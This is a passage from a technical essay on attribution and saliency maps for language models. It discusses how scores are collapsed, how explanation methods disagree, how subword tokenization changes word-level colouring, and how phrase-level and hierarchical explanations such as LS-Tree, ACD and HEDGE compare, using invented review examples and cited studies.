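A generated answer of $m$ tokens to a prompt of $n$ tokens has $m \times n$ scores. Each generated token also depends on the ones before it, which adds $m(m-1)/2$ scores. For a prompt of 400 tokens and an answer of 100, there are 40,000 scores over the prompt and 4,950 over the answer.

A grid such as Inseq's can show the whole table, but the prompt is then no longer running text. Tools such as Sequence Salience keep the running text but show the scores for only one output token at a time, so a reader has to remember a hundred maps to understand a hundred-token answer. The remaining option is to collapse the table into one row, usually by adding up the scores in each column. A prompt word that strongly favoured one output token and strongly opposed another can then end up without colour.

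Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, raise a different objection to collapsing. The usual procedure keeps only the direct influence of the prompt and discards the scores for how generated tokens influence one another. Suppose a prompt says "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "He gives away 2", and a model writes "That is 12 pens" and then "10 are left". Using invented numbers, let the first generated sentence depend entirely on the boxes, and let the second depend 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the gift, but not directly on the boxes. A map for "10 are left" that counts only direct influence colours the gift and leaves the boxes white, although the answer would be wrong without them.

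Walker and Ewetz keep all the scores as a graph, in which arrows run from earlier tokens to later ones. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the arrows into each generated token add up to 1. Influence then passes along the arrows by multiplication. The boxes get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 of the credit for "10 are left", and the gift keeps its 0.3. With the rescaled scores in a matrix $A$, one formula does this for all tokens at once:

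$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Walker and Ewetz tested this on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with tasks that take several steps, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent over the usual sums. The result is still one row of scores, so it fits on a coloured prompt. The price is that words which counted against the answer lose their negative scores. Without that step, they explain, values passed along the graph would oscillate in sign and cancel. The coloured prompt also doesn't show the route, and a reader would need the graph itself to see that the boxes worked through the figure of 12.

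### Uncertainty and disagreement

A single scale of shades cannot show error bars or the p-values that Rauba and colleagues compute. The scores often need error bars, because LIME and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run on the same model unless the program tries enough altered copies of the text.

Retraining adds another kind of variation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, start from the finding that the same model, trained on the same data with different random choices, can have very different explanations, and they argue for studying distributions of explanations. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) shows such distributions for short journalistic texts, with a box plot for every token drawn from 100 equivalent models. Every token had some relevance in at least a few of the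 models. In a small test in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of importance of "not" and "bad" flipped at a rate of 40 per cent across ten variants of a model. The scores there were attention weights, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. This variation doesn't make a map of one particular model wrong, but it matters when someone takes the map as a fact about the task or the training data and would have drawn another conclusion from the next training run.

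Methods also disagree about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. Methods widely treated as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories and explained its decisions with five methods. They listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each method and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share ten of their 20 tokens have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. Agreement was strong in clear-cut categories but fell markedly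 where the diagnosis was uncertain, which is where an auditor would most want an explanation.

How worrying this disagreement is depends on its cause. In the second invented model, "bad" has a Shapley value of −0.10, but deleting it lowers the output by 0.60, so a deletion method scores it +0.60. The Shapley map shows the word in faint red and the deletion map shows it in blue, and each is correct about what its method measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share such things as the baseline and the way of altering the text. Its first check is whether the methods explain the same output and use the same units.

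Other disagreements come from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two models on meaningless strings of 20 tokens with random labels. The models stayed around chance level. Since no token could help with the task, an unbiased method should have put its top score equally often at every position over thousands of strings. For strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient of one model strongly favoured the beginning, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. On real text, words darkened by such biases would look the same to a reader as any other dark words.

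Kamp and colleagues also found that the method furthest from the rest was usually the most biased. This is partly built into the comparison, because when most methods lie close to an even spread, the one furthest from them will tend to lie far from it too. On this evidence, I would not settle a disagreement between two maps by majority vote among methods.

### Summary or evidence

Even if the scores are certain and the methods agree, marking a word can mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two main readings. The marked words may be a summary containing everything that informed the decision, or evidence for a decision that may have rested on other words too.

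Suppose only "overlong" is marked in the invented review. This marking is sound as evidence, because the word alone gives −0.60, which is an unfavourable verdict, as is the verdict on the whole review. But it fails as a summary because it omits "Not bad", which offset most of the effect. The difference matters to someone who wants to dispute a decision, because the complaint that the model ignored an unmarked passage makes sense only if the marking is a summary.

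Jacovi and Goldberg show that the summary reading is not guaranteed even for models in which one component selects words and a second receives only those words. They trained a separate classifier to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the marked words, without the words themselves. For one model of film reviews, it was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The first component may therefore have already made the decision and passed it on through the pattern of marks, although the experiment doesn't prove that the second component used the pattern. Their remedy is to have the model decide on the full text, then select words, and then check that those words alone lead to the same decision. This secures the evidence reading but gives up the summary reading.

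Shaded maps usually come without such a check. The program computes the scores after the decision, which fits reading the map as evidence, but scores that add up to the output can lead readers to treat it as a full account. Schuff and colleagues point out that people also mark text for other purposes, such as memorizing a passage or flagging something surprising, and may interpret a model's explanation with those purposes in mind.

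### The map as a first look

A defender of coloured text can reply that a map need not be a complete description, because it only suggests where to look and experiments on the model settle what is going on. Strobelt and colleagues built their translation tool for this way of working. In their main example, the analyst traced the missing "dark" to the search for the best sentence, then forced the search to include the word and got the correct translation. In another example, with a model that converts written dates to numbers, the analyst compared "March" with "May" and saw the attention lines shift from "r" and "c" to "y", the letters that tell the two months apart.

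The reply works well for a developer who wants to find a suspicious word and can rerun the model. If a person's name is dark in a request for legal advice, the developer can swap the name in a minute, and a false alarm wastes little time.

A coloured map works less well for showing that a word does not matter. A word that contributes −0.50 when added first and +0.50 when added after another word has a Shapley value of 0 and no colour, so the map gives readers no reason to test it. Deleting each word of an $n$-word text in turn would expose many such cases in $n+1$ runs of the model, but that test doesn't use the map. It would still miss redundant words like "great" and "superb", because their effect shows only when both are missing, and testing all pairs takes another $n(n-1)/2$ runs. People who receive a coloured text with a decision about them usually can't run the model at all.

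## Subwords, characters and words: how the unit changes the picture

So far, the map of "Not bad, but overlong." has had one score per word. If the tokenizer splits "overlong" into "over" and "long", an attribution method returns a score for each piece. Whoever makes the map then has to decide whether to colour the pieces separately or combine their scores into one for the whole word, and if they combine them, by what rule.

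### How tokenizers split words

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of pieces, which a program compiles from a large collection of text before the model's training begins. Byte-pair encoding, a common procedure, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, regardless of meaning. Suppose the collection contains "long" ten times, "song" six times, "longer" four times and "lone" three times. The pair "o" and "n" occurs 23 times, more than any other, so "on" becomes the first new piece. The most common pair is then "on" and "g", which occurs 20 times, so "ong" becomes the second. "L" and "ong" occur together 14 times, so "long" becomes the third. If the vocabulary is then full, "long" is one token and "song" is two, "s" and "ong".

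Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, describe the main variants. WordPiece, which BERT uses, joins the pieces whose merger makes the training text most probable, while the unigram method starts from a very large vocabulary and discards pieces until it reaches the desired size. All the variants rely on statistics, so models split the same word in different places. Of the eight models listed in the paper, four split the geological term "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", three split it into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama 2 splits it into four pieces. A saliency map could therefore colour the prefix "anti" separately for only half of these models.

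They also tested the tokenizers on 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended" and "effortless". The best tokenizer, T5's, kept the affix as a separate piece in about 75 per cent of them, and BERT's in about half. In most failures the tokenizer merged the affix into a larger piece, as when "illogical" begins with the token "ill". Red on "ill" would then look like a response to the idea of illness. Writing the words with a hyphen ("un-intended") raised Llama 2's rate from 66 to 98 per cent, so a change of punctuation can change the units of the map.

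Vocabulary size also matters. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) trained WordPiece tokenizers with 2,000 to 128,000 pieces. The smallest split the average word into more than six tokens, while the largest left most words whole, averaging fewer than 1.2 tokens per word. But on a separate list of inflected words, some tokenizers with 20,000 and even 128,000 pieces split words at almost every character, so the trend is less regular than the averages suggest.

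### Colouring the pieces or the word

Suppose the attribution method gives "over" −0.45 and "long" −0.15, and all other scores stay the same. The table shows four ways to draw "overlong". Colour strength is the score divided by the largest magnitude in the map.

| Treatment of "overlong" | Its score | Total of all scores | Its colour strength | Colour strength of "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pieces | −0.45 and −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.90 and −0.30 | +1.00 |
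| Merged by sum | −0.60 | −0.20 | −1.00 | +0.83 |
| Merged by mean | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.60 | +1.00 |
| Merged by largest in size | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.90 | +1.00 |

A reader who sees a strong red "over" next to a pale "long" may conclude that the film's length had little effect on the model's prediction. That could be a misreading, because neither piece means "overlong" by itself. But the strong colour on "over" could also be accurate, if the model has learned from words like "overrated" and "overdone" to associate "over" with negative reviews. Merging the pieces into one coloured word prevents the misreading, but it also hides any such association.

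The rule for merging subword scores determines which word ranks highest. "Overlong" ranks first when the scores are summed, but second, behind "Not", when they are averaged or only the largest is kept. Averaging also makes the total positive, so a reader who added up the colours would expect a favourable verdict, although the model gave an unfavourable one.

The sum keeps the total because it only regroups the scores. Completeness, which integrated gradients have, therefore carries over from the tokens to the words:

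$$\sum_{W} \sum_{i \in W} s_i = \sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

Here $W$ runs over the words and $i$ over the tokens in each word. Averaging divides a word's credit by its number of tokens, so a word split into four tokens keeps a quarter of its credit, while a one-token word keeps all of it. This shifts colour from rare words to common ones. Taking the largest score ignores the word's other tokens. Either rule can match the total by coincidence, but only summing always does.

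Summing the scores of a word's pieces can mislead when the pieces have opposite signs. If "fear" in "fearless" scores −0.40 and "less" scores +0.45, the sum is +0.05 and the word is almost white. This is correct as a net effect, but the reader can't tell that the word contains two of the strongest influences in the text. The mean, +0.025, has the same problem. Using the score with the largest absolute value, +0.45, gives the word a strong colour but leaves out the opposing piece.

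The word "maximum" in a caption is also ambiguous when scores can be negative. The ordinary maximum of −0.45 and −0.15 is −0.15, so a program that takes the word literally would pick the score of the weaker piece of "overlong".

For scores without a sign the argument for the sum disappears. Gradient norms don't add up to the output, so there is no total to preserve, and their sum tends to grow with the number of pieces. A rare word in four pieces with norms of 0.10 each gets 0.40 and overtakes a one-token word with 0.30. The mean prevents this, although it may overcorrect. A third possibility is to treat the pieces' embeddings as one long list and take the norm of its gradient. Two pieces with norms of 0.30 and 0.40 then give

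$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.40^2} = 0.50$$

compared with 0.70 for the sum and 0.35 for the mean. Sequence Salience sums norms as well as signed scores, so its word maps are open to this objection when the user chooses norms.

### Three rules in use

Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining subword scores into word scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) uses SHAP scores for the probability of "biased" to compare two classifiers that mark news sentences as biased or unbiased. Ghosh merges tokens into words because bias is easier to interpret in whole words, and sums their scores to preserve the additive property of Shapley values, which is a valid reason for SHAP scores.

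Ghosh then ranks words by the average magnitude of their scores across the test sentences. For one of the classifiers, "heartlessness" and "flippantly" are near the top. A tokenizer probably splits such words into several pieces, in which case averaging the pieces' scores instead of summing them would have placed the words lower. Because Ghosh takes magnitudes only after summing, a word like "fearless" in the invented example would rank low if its two pieces had strong but opposite effects.

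Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, average subword scores to choose which words to highlight in a survey of human readers. For example, BERT's tokenizer cuts "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents". They say they merge subwords to avoid additional complexity, but this doesn't explain why they use the mean. For units larger than a word they sum scores instead, citing the fact that SHAP values and integrated gradients add up to the output. That reasoning would also support summing the subword scores for "ailments".

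*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the maximum. It trains a small network on words marked by people to learn which attention patterns go with importance. The marks apply to whole words, but BERT works with subwords, so Mihaila copies each word's mark to all its pieces for training and gives each word the maximum of its pieces' scores for evaluation. The stated reasons are to match the human marks and to make the evaluation independent of how words are split.

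The maximum suits this purpose because it is natural, in a yes-or-no task, to count a word as marked if any of its pieces is. But the scores still depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. "Overlong" might score −0.60 under a tokenizer that kept it whole, while the largest score among its pieces, ignoring sign, is −0.45. Mihaila's comparison doesn't test this, since all the methods in it use the same BERT tokenizer. The paper also doesn't recommend the maximum for drawing maps.

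Of the three papers, only Ghosh's gives a reason relevant to what a reader sees, and that reason supports using the sum for signed scores that add up to the output. If another rule is used for such scores, the caption should at least name it, because the rule alone can change the top-ranked word, as in the "overlong" example.

### Merging afterwards or scoring words directly

Summing the Shapley values of a word's tokens can give a different score from treating the word as one unit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are all present and 0 otherwise, and that *a* and *b* together form one word. When the tokens are added one at a time, the last one raises the output from 0 to 1. Each token is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the word *ab* gets a total of 2/3. If the method adds *ab* as a whole, there are only two possible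 orders. *ab* is last in one and *c* in the other, so each gets 1/2.

The scores add up to 1 in both results, but scoring tokens also involves texts that contain half a word, such as *a* and *c* without *b*. The summed score then depends on the tokenizer. If *ab* were split into four tokens instead of two, all of them necessary, it would get 4/5 of the credit and *c* would get 1/5. Scoring the words directly would still give each 1/2.

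Shapley values make it possible to say exactly when the two procedures differ. Any joint effect that needs a set $T$ of tokens goes in equal shares to the tokens in $T$. A word $W$ therefore receives the following fractions of it:

$$\text{summed afterwards: } \frac{|T \cap W|}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \text{scored directly: } \frac{1}{k_T}$$

where $k_T$ is the number of words that have at least one token in $T$, and $W$ is one of them. For a single token both fractions are 1. For two tokens in different words both are 1/2, and for two tokens in the same word both are 1. The procedures can thus disagree only about joint effects of three or more tokens. "Overlong" in the invented model has no joint effects with other words, so its score is −0.60 either way.

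Direct scoring also requires trying fewer combinations. Splitting "overlong" in two doubles the number of subsets of the invented review from 16 to 32. For longer texts, where software estimates the Shapley values, Zafar and colleagues point out that larger units can give more accurate results for the same amount of computation. Their experiments confirm that merged and direct scores differ, but only for sentences.

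This choice does not exist for integrated gradients, because the method moves all embeddings along the path at once and returns scores for the tokens. Zafar and colleagues therefore use only the summed version with it.

A method that tracks tokens inside the model can run into the same difference. In Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, each internal state consists of one component per input token, and the method carries these components through the layers with the attention weights held fixed. Part of each layer consists of many small units called neurons, whose outputs the method must divide among the components. The share of component $m$ depends on its relevance $a_m$ to the neuron:

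$$\alpha_m = \frac{\exp a_m}{\sum_{m'} \exp a_{m'}}$$

If three tokens all have a relevance of 0, each gets 1/3, and a word made of two of them gets 2/3. If the word were a single component from the start, its relevance would be 0 + 0 = 0, and it would get 1/2. This difference comes from the formula, not from Shapley values.

Hong and colleagues tested their method by masking the highest-scoring subwords and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Their method can also score whole words, but they used subwords to make the comparison with other methods fair. Their results therefore support the ranking of subwords, and a map that merges subwords into words would need its own test. Common words are often single tokens, in which case the subword's score is also the word's score. In their example of a prompt that the model completes with "Germany", the two highest scores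 belong to whole words, "capital" (5.27) and "Berlin" (3.48).

### What the pieces reveal

Colouring the pieces of a word separately can show information that a single score for the whole word hides. Truong and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a language model, whether single words were positive, negative or neutral, and computed integrated gradients for its answers. In the examples they show, negative affixes have high scores where they turn a positive or neutral root into a negative word. A merged map would colour the whole word without showing which part was responsible. However, these examples were selected, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the scores when the task was to say whether a word contains a negation.

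Their other experiments suggest caution in interpreting a darkly coloured prefix. They attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", and asked the models whether each contained a negation. GPT-4 recognized only 43 per cent of the negative affixes, but never mistook another affix for a negative one. Most of the models' errors involved affixes such as "a-" and "re-", whose meaning depends on the word they are attached to. The models apparently needed to recognize the whole word to tell whether it contained a negation.

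A reader can more easily make the opposite error and see a negative prefix where there is none. T5's tokenizer cuts "unidirectional" after "un", so a subword map would show what looks like a negative prefix. Flan-T5 correctly classified 96 per cent of 330 words that begin or end with a token that only resembles a negative affix, so the split may mislead a reader of the map even though it rarely causes the model to make a mistake.

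Turkish puts more information inside words than English does. "Gelmeyecekti" means roughly "was not going to come", and it consists of four meaningful parts, or morphemes: "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). Altinok trained small models on texts split into morphemes and drew heat maps of their decisions. In the sentence classification examples, negation morphemes and endings that change a word's part of speech have strong colours. For a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the endings for number, case and tense outweigh the stems.

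Altinok also drew maps for models that read whole words. In these maps, a verb such as "etmedi", which contains the negation "me", has a single colour, so the negation can't be coloured separately from the rest of the verb. The two sets of maps come from different models, so the differences between them may not be due to the display alone.

The word maps also print words that the models never received. The models' vocabularies covered 80 per cent of the running words in the training text, and every other word reached the model as the same symbol for "unknown". In a sentence with dates and names, the dates have strong colours and "Pekin'i" (Beijing, with a case ending) has a weak one. The model received only the unknown symbol in place of the name, but a reader could take the weak colour to mean that the city's name mattered little to the output.

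### The probability of a word in pieces

Subword pieces cause a related error when the word is in the output. Many tokenizers attach the space to the front of a word, so the token " over" shows where a word begins but not where it ends. It could be the whole word "over" or the start of "overlong" or "overdue". Suppose a model gives " over" a probability of 0.10 at the start of a new word, and the token after " over" continues the word 30 per cent of the time. The word "over" then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the longer words share the remaining 0.03. Reporting 0.10 for "over" and also counting the longer words gives a total of 0.13, which is more than the probability of the token they all begin with.

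For a word made of $k$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the correct formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens and then requires the word to end:

$$P(\text{word}) = \left[\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(t_j \mid \text{text so far})\right] \times P(\text{the word ends} \mid \text{text so far, including } t_k)$$

The first factor in a word's probability assumes that a new word is beginning. If the program leaves out the last factor, a map that colours each word by its probability will make "over" look more expected than it was.

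The same omission affects attribution maps. When a user clicks on the output token " over", the map explains why the model produced that token, whether or not "long" came next. To explain the whole word, one can use the logarithm of its probability, which turns the product into a sum. With Shapley values, integrated gradients or gradient times input, the word's map over the prompt is the sum of its tokens' maps, plus a map for the word ending there. Prompt words that made the model choose "overlong" rather than "overdue" show up only in the map for "long".

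### Characters and bytes

Some models take single characters as input, so their saliency maps can colour every letter. In principle, such a map shows whether a misspelling, a capital letter or a word ending affects the model's output, and it avoids the tokenizer's arbitrary splits. The coloured characters in Karpathy and colleagues' study don't indicate what such a map would look like, because their colours showed activation rather than saliency.

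Attribution maps of Turkish models that read characters would probably bring out endings and spelling more than relations between distant words. Altinok's results for such models support this indirectly, but accuracy scores can't confirm it. The models reached 84.3 per cent accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews and got 96 per cent of the grammatical features of words right, though the second figure is inflated by averaging over features that most words don't have. For case, which matters in almost every Turkish noun, accuracy was 88 per cent. The models' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical had a correlation of only 0.08 with the right answers.

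Character maps are likely to look noisy because a letter has hardly any effect without its neighbours. Suppose a model's output falls by 0.60 when the input contains the complete word "bad" or the complete word "terrible". Shapley values divide the −0.60 equally among the letters, so each letter of "bad" gets −0.20 and each letter of "terrible" gets −0.075. The longer word looks much paler although its effect is the same. Deleting one letter at a time instead overstates the total effect, because every deletion destroys the word. Each letter scores −0.60, so the letters of "terrible" add up to −4.80.

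In a real model, the letters of a word would also get different scores, depending on what each deletion leaves behind. Deleting the last letter of "not" leaves "no", which is still a negation, while deleting the first leaves "ot". A map could therefore show a dark "n" and a pale "t" for reasons that have little to do with the review. Estimating the scores adds more noise, since the invented review has 22 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and so over four million subsets.

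Bytes, the units in which computers store text, are smaller still. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, the Turkish letter "ş" two and most Chinese characters three. A program can't colour a third of a character, so it has to combine the bytes' scores first, again by sum, mean or maximum. Taking the mean would divide a three-byte Chinese character's total score by three and leave an English letter's unchanged. Tokenizers that build tokens from bytes, such as GPT-2's, can have the same problem when a token ends in the middle of a character.

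### Long words and texts without spaces

Merging scores to the word level assumes that words are of comparable size, which isn't true across languages. The Turkish word "evlerimizden" means "from our houses" and consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from). Giving this word a single colour hides as much detail as giving all three English words a single colour. The same software with the same settings can therefore produce a map that looks detailed in English but is coarse in Turkish.

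Leaving subwords unmerged helps only if they match morphemes, and often they don't. Altinok compared where WordPiece tokenizers split individual words with a morphological analysis of those words. The tokenizers split 62 per cent of common nouns at the end of the stem but only 18 per cent of common verbs, averaged over vocabularies of 5,000 to 52,000 pieces. Altinok recommends vocabularies of moderate size, where frequent endings tend to be separate tokens.

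A program that draws a saliency map can merge tokens, but it can't divide one token's score among the parts of a word. The Turkish word "evleriniz" (your houses) consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural) and "iniz" (your), but a tokenizer with a very large vocabulary split it into "evlerini" and "z". The first token contains "ev", "ler" and most of "iniz", so the map can't show how much of the token's score belongs to each.

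Texts without spaces have no visible words to merge tokens into. Truong and colleagues note that the usual ways of building a subword vocabulary assume spaces between words, so Chinese, for example, first needs a program that finds the words. SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer, avoids this step by treating the text as one continuous stream, but its tokens may not be words.

A word map of Chinese depends on a segmentation that the model may never have used. The characters 研究生命 can be split into 研究 and 生命 ("to study life") or into 研究生 and 命 ("graduate student" and "fate"). If the third character has a high score, the first split puts the colour on "life" and the second puts it on "graduate student". Colouring each character separately avoids that decision, but the reader has to group the characters into words.

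## Phrases, sentences and paragraphs as the unit

Researchers propose larger units mainly because phrases carry meanings that their single words lack, and because long texts have too many words to colour one by one. Chen and Jordan (2019) give some evidence for the first reason in *LS-Tree*. They compared the word scores of neural models with the weights of a linear model, which gives a word the same weight in every text. For BERT, the average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.48 on three collections of reviews, so a word's contribution apparently depends a good deal on the text around it.

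Tenney and colleagues point out that prompts now run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Zafar and colleagues note that highlighted words are scattered over the page, often repeat one another, and appear without the context that gives them meaning.

It is not obvious what should count as a phrase. For an experiment with readers, Jacovi and colleagues identified phrases by both grammar (two neighbouring words that meet one step up in a parse tree) and statistics (how strongly two words are associated in seven million Wikipedia sentences).

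### Scores on a parse tree

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar that joins words into phrases and phrases into larger ones. In the invented review "Not bad, but overlong.", "Not" and "bad" join at one node, which joins "but" and "overlong" at the root. Counting the four words, the tree has six nodes.

Chen and Jordan run the model once per node, keeping only the words under that node. They then look for the word scores $\psi_i$ that best reproduce all these outputs:

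$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S} \Big[ v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i \Big]^2, \qquad v(S) = f(S) - f(\varnothing)$$

where $S$ runs over the nodes. The first invented model returns 0 for "Not", −0.60 for "bad", 0 for "but", −0.60 for "overlong", +0.40 for "Not bad" and −0.20 for everything. The best fit gives the words +0.36, −0.24, +0.09 and −0.51. As a flat map this is no improvement, since "but" gets some colour although it never changes the output.

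The more useful result is a score for each phrase. It measures how far the word scores move when the phrase joins the fit, with all larger phrases around it left out. Without "Not bad", the fitted scores of its two words are 0 and −0.60. With it they are +0.33 and −0.27, so each rises by 0.33 and the phrase scores +0.67. A single word's score in the tree is just the model's output for that word. The coloured tree therefore has a white "Not", a red "bad" and a blue node above them, which shows that the praise comes from the combination. (Chen and Jordan's own figure uses red for positive.)

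The fit isn't perfect, though. The root scores +0.24, which suggests an interaction between "overlong" and the rest of the review that the invented model doesn't have. The word scores cannot fully account for the interaction between "Not" and "bad", so part of it ends up in the root's score.

In one film review that BERT classified correctly, the strongest interaction was at the node that joins "funny" with "but perilously slight". A model that only adds up word weights can't represent that contrast. The method takes little computation because the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of words. But it can only colour phrases that the parser identifies, whether or not the model processes them as units.

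### Merging and splitting spans

Hierarchical methods use the model's own behaviour to find the phrases. They first need a way to score a phrase, and *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced one for the LSTM, called contextual decomposition. It splits each internal state $h_t$ of the network into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

$\beta_t$ is the contribution of the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words. The final $\beta$ gives the phrase's score, which generally differs from the sum of its words' scores. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) objects that $\beta_t$ still depends on words outside the phrase, because some steps of the calculation use them.

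Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the decomposition to other networks and used it to build phrases from single words. Their method, ACD, scores every word and starts from the highest-scoring ones. It tries adding one neighbouring word to each and ranks the results by how much the extra word changes the score. The best candidates become phrases, which can grow in the same way until every word is included.

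The result is a stack of rows, with single words at the bottom, longer phrases above them and the whole sentence at the top. Blue marks positive, white neutral and red negative. In one example, an LSTM wrongly classified a review as positive. The stack correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only in the row where the two phrases were joined.

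*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that divides a text from the top down. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a span in two. At each step it computes the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut, averaged over cases with and without the neighbouring spans, and cuts where the interaction is weakest. After $n-1$ cuts, a text of $n$ words is divided into single words. A span's score is the model's output for the predicted class, given that span alone, minus its highest output for any other class.

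In the invented review, HEDGE would separate "Not" from "bad" last, because theirs is the only interaction. The invented model has a single output, so the table simply uses that output for each span:

| Row | Spans and their scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not bad, but overlong (−0.20) |
| 2 | Not bad (+0.40), but overlong (−0.60) |
| 3 | Not bad (+0.40), but (0), overlong (−0.60) |
| 4 | Not (0), bad (−0.60), but (0), overlong (−0.60) |

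This display can distinguish models that have the same flat map of Shapley values. The additive model and the second invented model had the same flat map as this model, and their first three rows are the same too. But in the last row the additive model has +0.50 for "Not" and −0.10 for "bad", while the second model has −0.20 and −0.80.

### What the layers cost

The drawback is the space and effort required. HEDGE's full display has one row for each word in the text, so a 20-word sentence fills 20 rows, and a 400-word prompt would need 400 rows of 400 words each.

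Readers also have to learn that the values behind the colours in a row need not sum to the review's score. The last row in the table totals −1.20, although the review scores −0.20. "Bad" is strongly red there because the model scores the word as strongly negative by itself, so the colour shows little about the word's effect in the review.

The phrases can also be awkward. HEDGE found that "waste of good" was the most important span in "a waste of good performance", and in another review it found that BERT relied on "not a bad". Both phrases stop before the noun, so neither would be a node in a parse tree. They may describe the model accurately, but people don't naturally read in such pieces.

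Both methods also form phrases only from neighbouring words, so in "I did not find a single scene funny", "not" and "funny" can share a colour only if every word between them shares it too. *PE* (2024), which proposes a competing method, criticizes HEDGE for ignoring interactions between distant words.

Neither team's experiments with people settle whether the layers are worth adding. Singh and colleagues showed eleven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, explanations of two predictions from each of two models, and asked which model was more accurate. The study used only sentences of five to twenty words, for ease of visualization. With film reviews, the students picked the more accurate model more often using ACD than using integrated gradients or word deletion. They did not do significantly better with ACD than with plain contextual decomposition, which has no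 hierarchy, but they ranked ACD significantly higher for how much it made them trust a model.

Chen and colleagues had nine crowdworkers guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 film reviews, given the text and the highest-scoring word or phrase from each method. The guesses matched the model's predictions in 89 per cent of cases with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME and 68 per cent with ACD. LIME, which scores single words, therefore came close to HEDGE and did much better than ACD, both of which score phrases. The test did not include the layered display, and Chen and colleagues capped the phrases at five words because the longer ones that HEDGE and ACD can produce are "not user-friendly".

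### Highlighted sentences against highlighted words

Sentences are easier to find than phrases because punctuation usually marks where they end. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues compared sentences with tokens for BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind) and a smaller version of each. The models classified film reviews by sentiment, medical abstracts by condition, and Wikipedia articles by whether their tone was promotional.

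They first tested how stable the explanations were. They trained each model twice from different random starting points and used the Jaccard index to compare the top quarter of units in the two explanations. With SHAP scores, sentences overlapped more than tokens for all four models on the reviews and the abstracts, by a median of 5 to 22 points. On the Wikipedia articles, tokens overlapped more, by 4 to 25 points. The articles average 117 sentences, the reviews ten and the abstracts eight, so sentences had the advantage only where there were few to choose from.

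A second test compared explanations from the trained model with those from a copy that had the same encoder, the large part that processes the text, but random weights in the layers that assign a class. Lower overlap is better in this test, because an explanation should change when the trained weights in those layers are replaced. Sentences had the lower overlap in ten of twelve cases.

That result may be partly due to the small number of sentences. Two random selections of two sentences from ten share none 62 per cent of the time, so their median overlap is 0. Two random selections of 60 words from 240 share about 15, an overlap of 0.14. Chance alone would therefore put sentences 14 points ahead, and their observed lead on film reviews was 11 to 17 points for three of the models. But if the top quarter of ten sentences is rounded up to three, the median overlap by chance is 0.20, which favours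 tokens. With integrated gradients, tokens did better on this test in ten of twelve cases.

Sentences had a clearer advantage when Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model. The top sentences agreed more from run to run than the top tokens in every case, by 12 to 67 points. But this held only when SHAP treated each sentence as one unit from the start. When they summed token scores into sentence scores afterwards, the sentences were less stable than the tokens in eight of twelve cases. The gain therefore comes from estimating fewer scores, and merging token colours into sentences afterwards doesn't produce it.

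In the study with readers, crowdworkers classified film reviews and extracts from Wikipedia articles. Some saw no highlights, some saw highlighted words and others saw highlighted sentences. To keep the comparison fair, Zafar and colleagues highlighted at most 10 per cent of each text and cut off any sentence that went over the limit. An average review has 232 words in ten sentences, so one sentence of average length reaches the limit, and readers in the sentence group must often have seen only fragments highlighted.

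| Highlighting | Reviews: correct | Reviews: minutes for 50 texts | Articles: correct | Articles: minutes for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35 | 62% | 38 |
| Words | 80% | 35 | 61% | 52 |
| Sentences | 84% | 35 | 65% | 34 |

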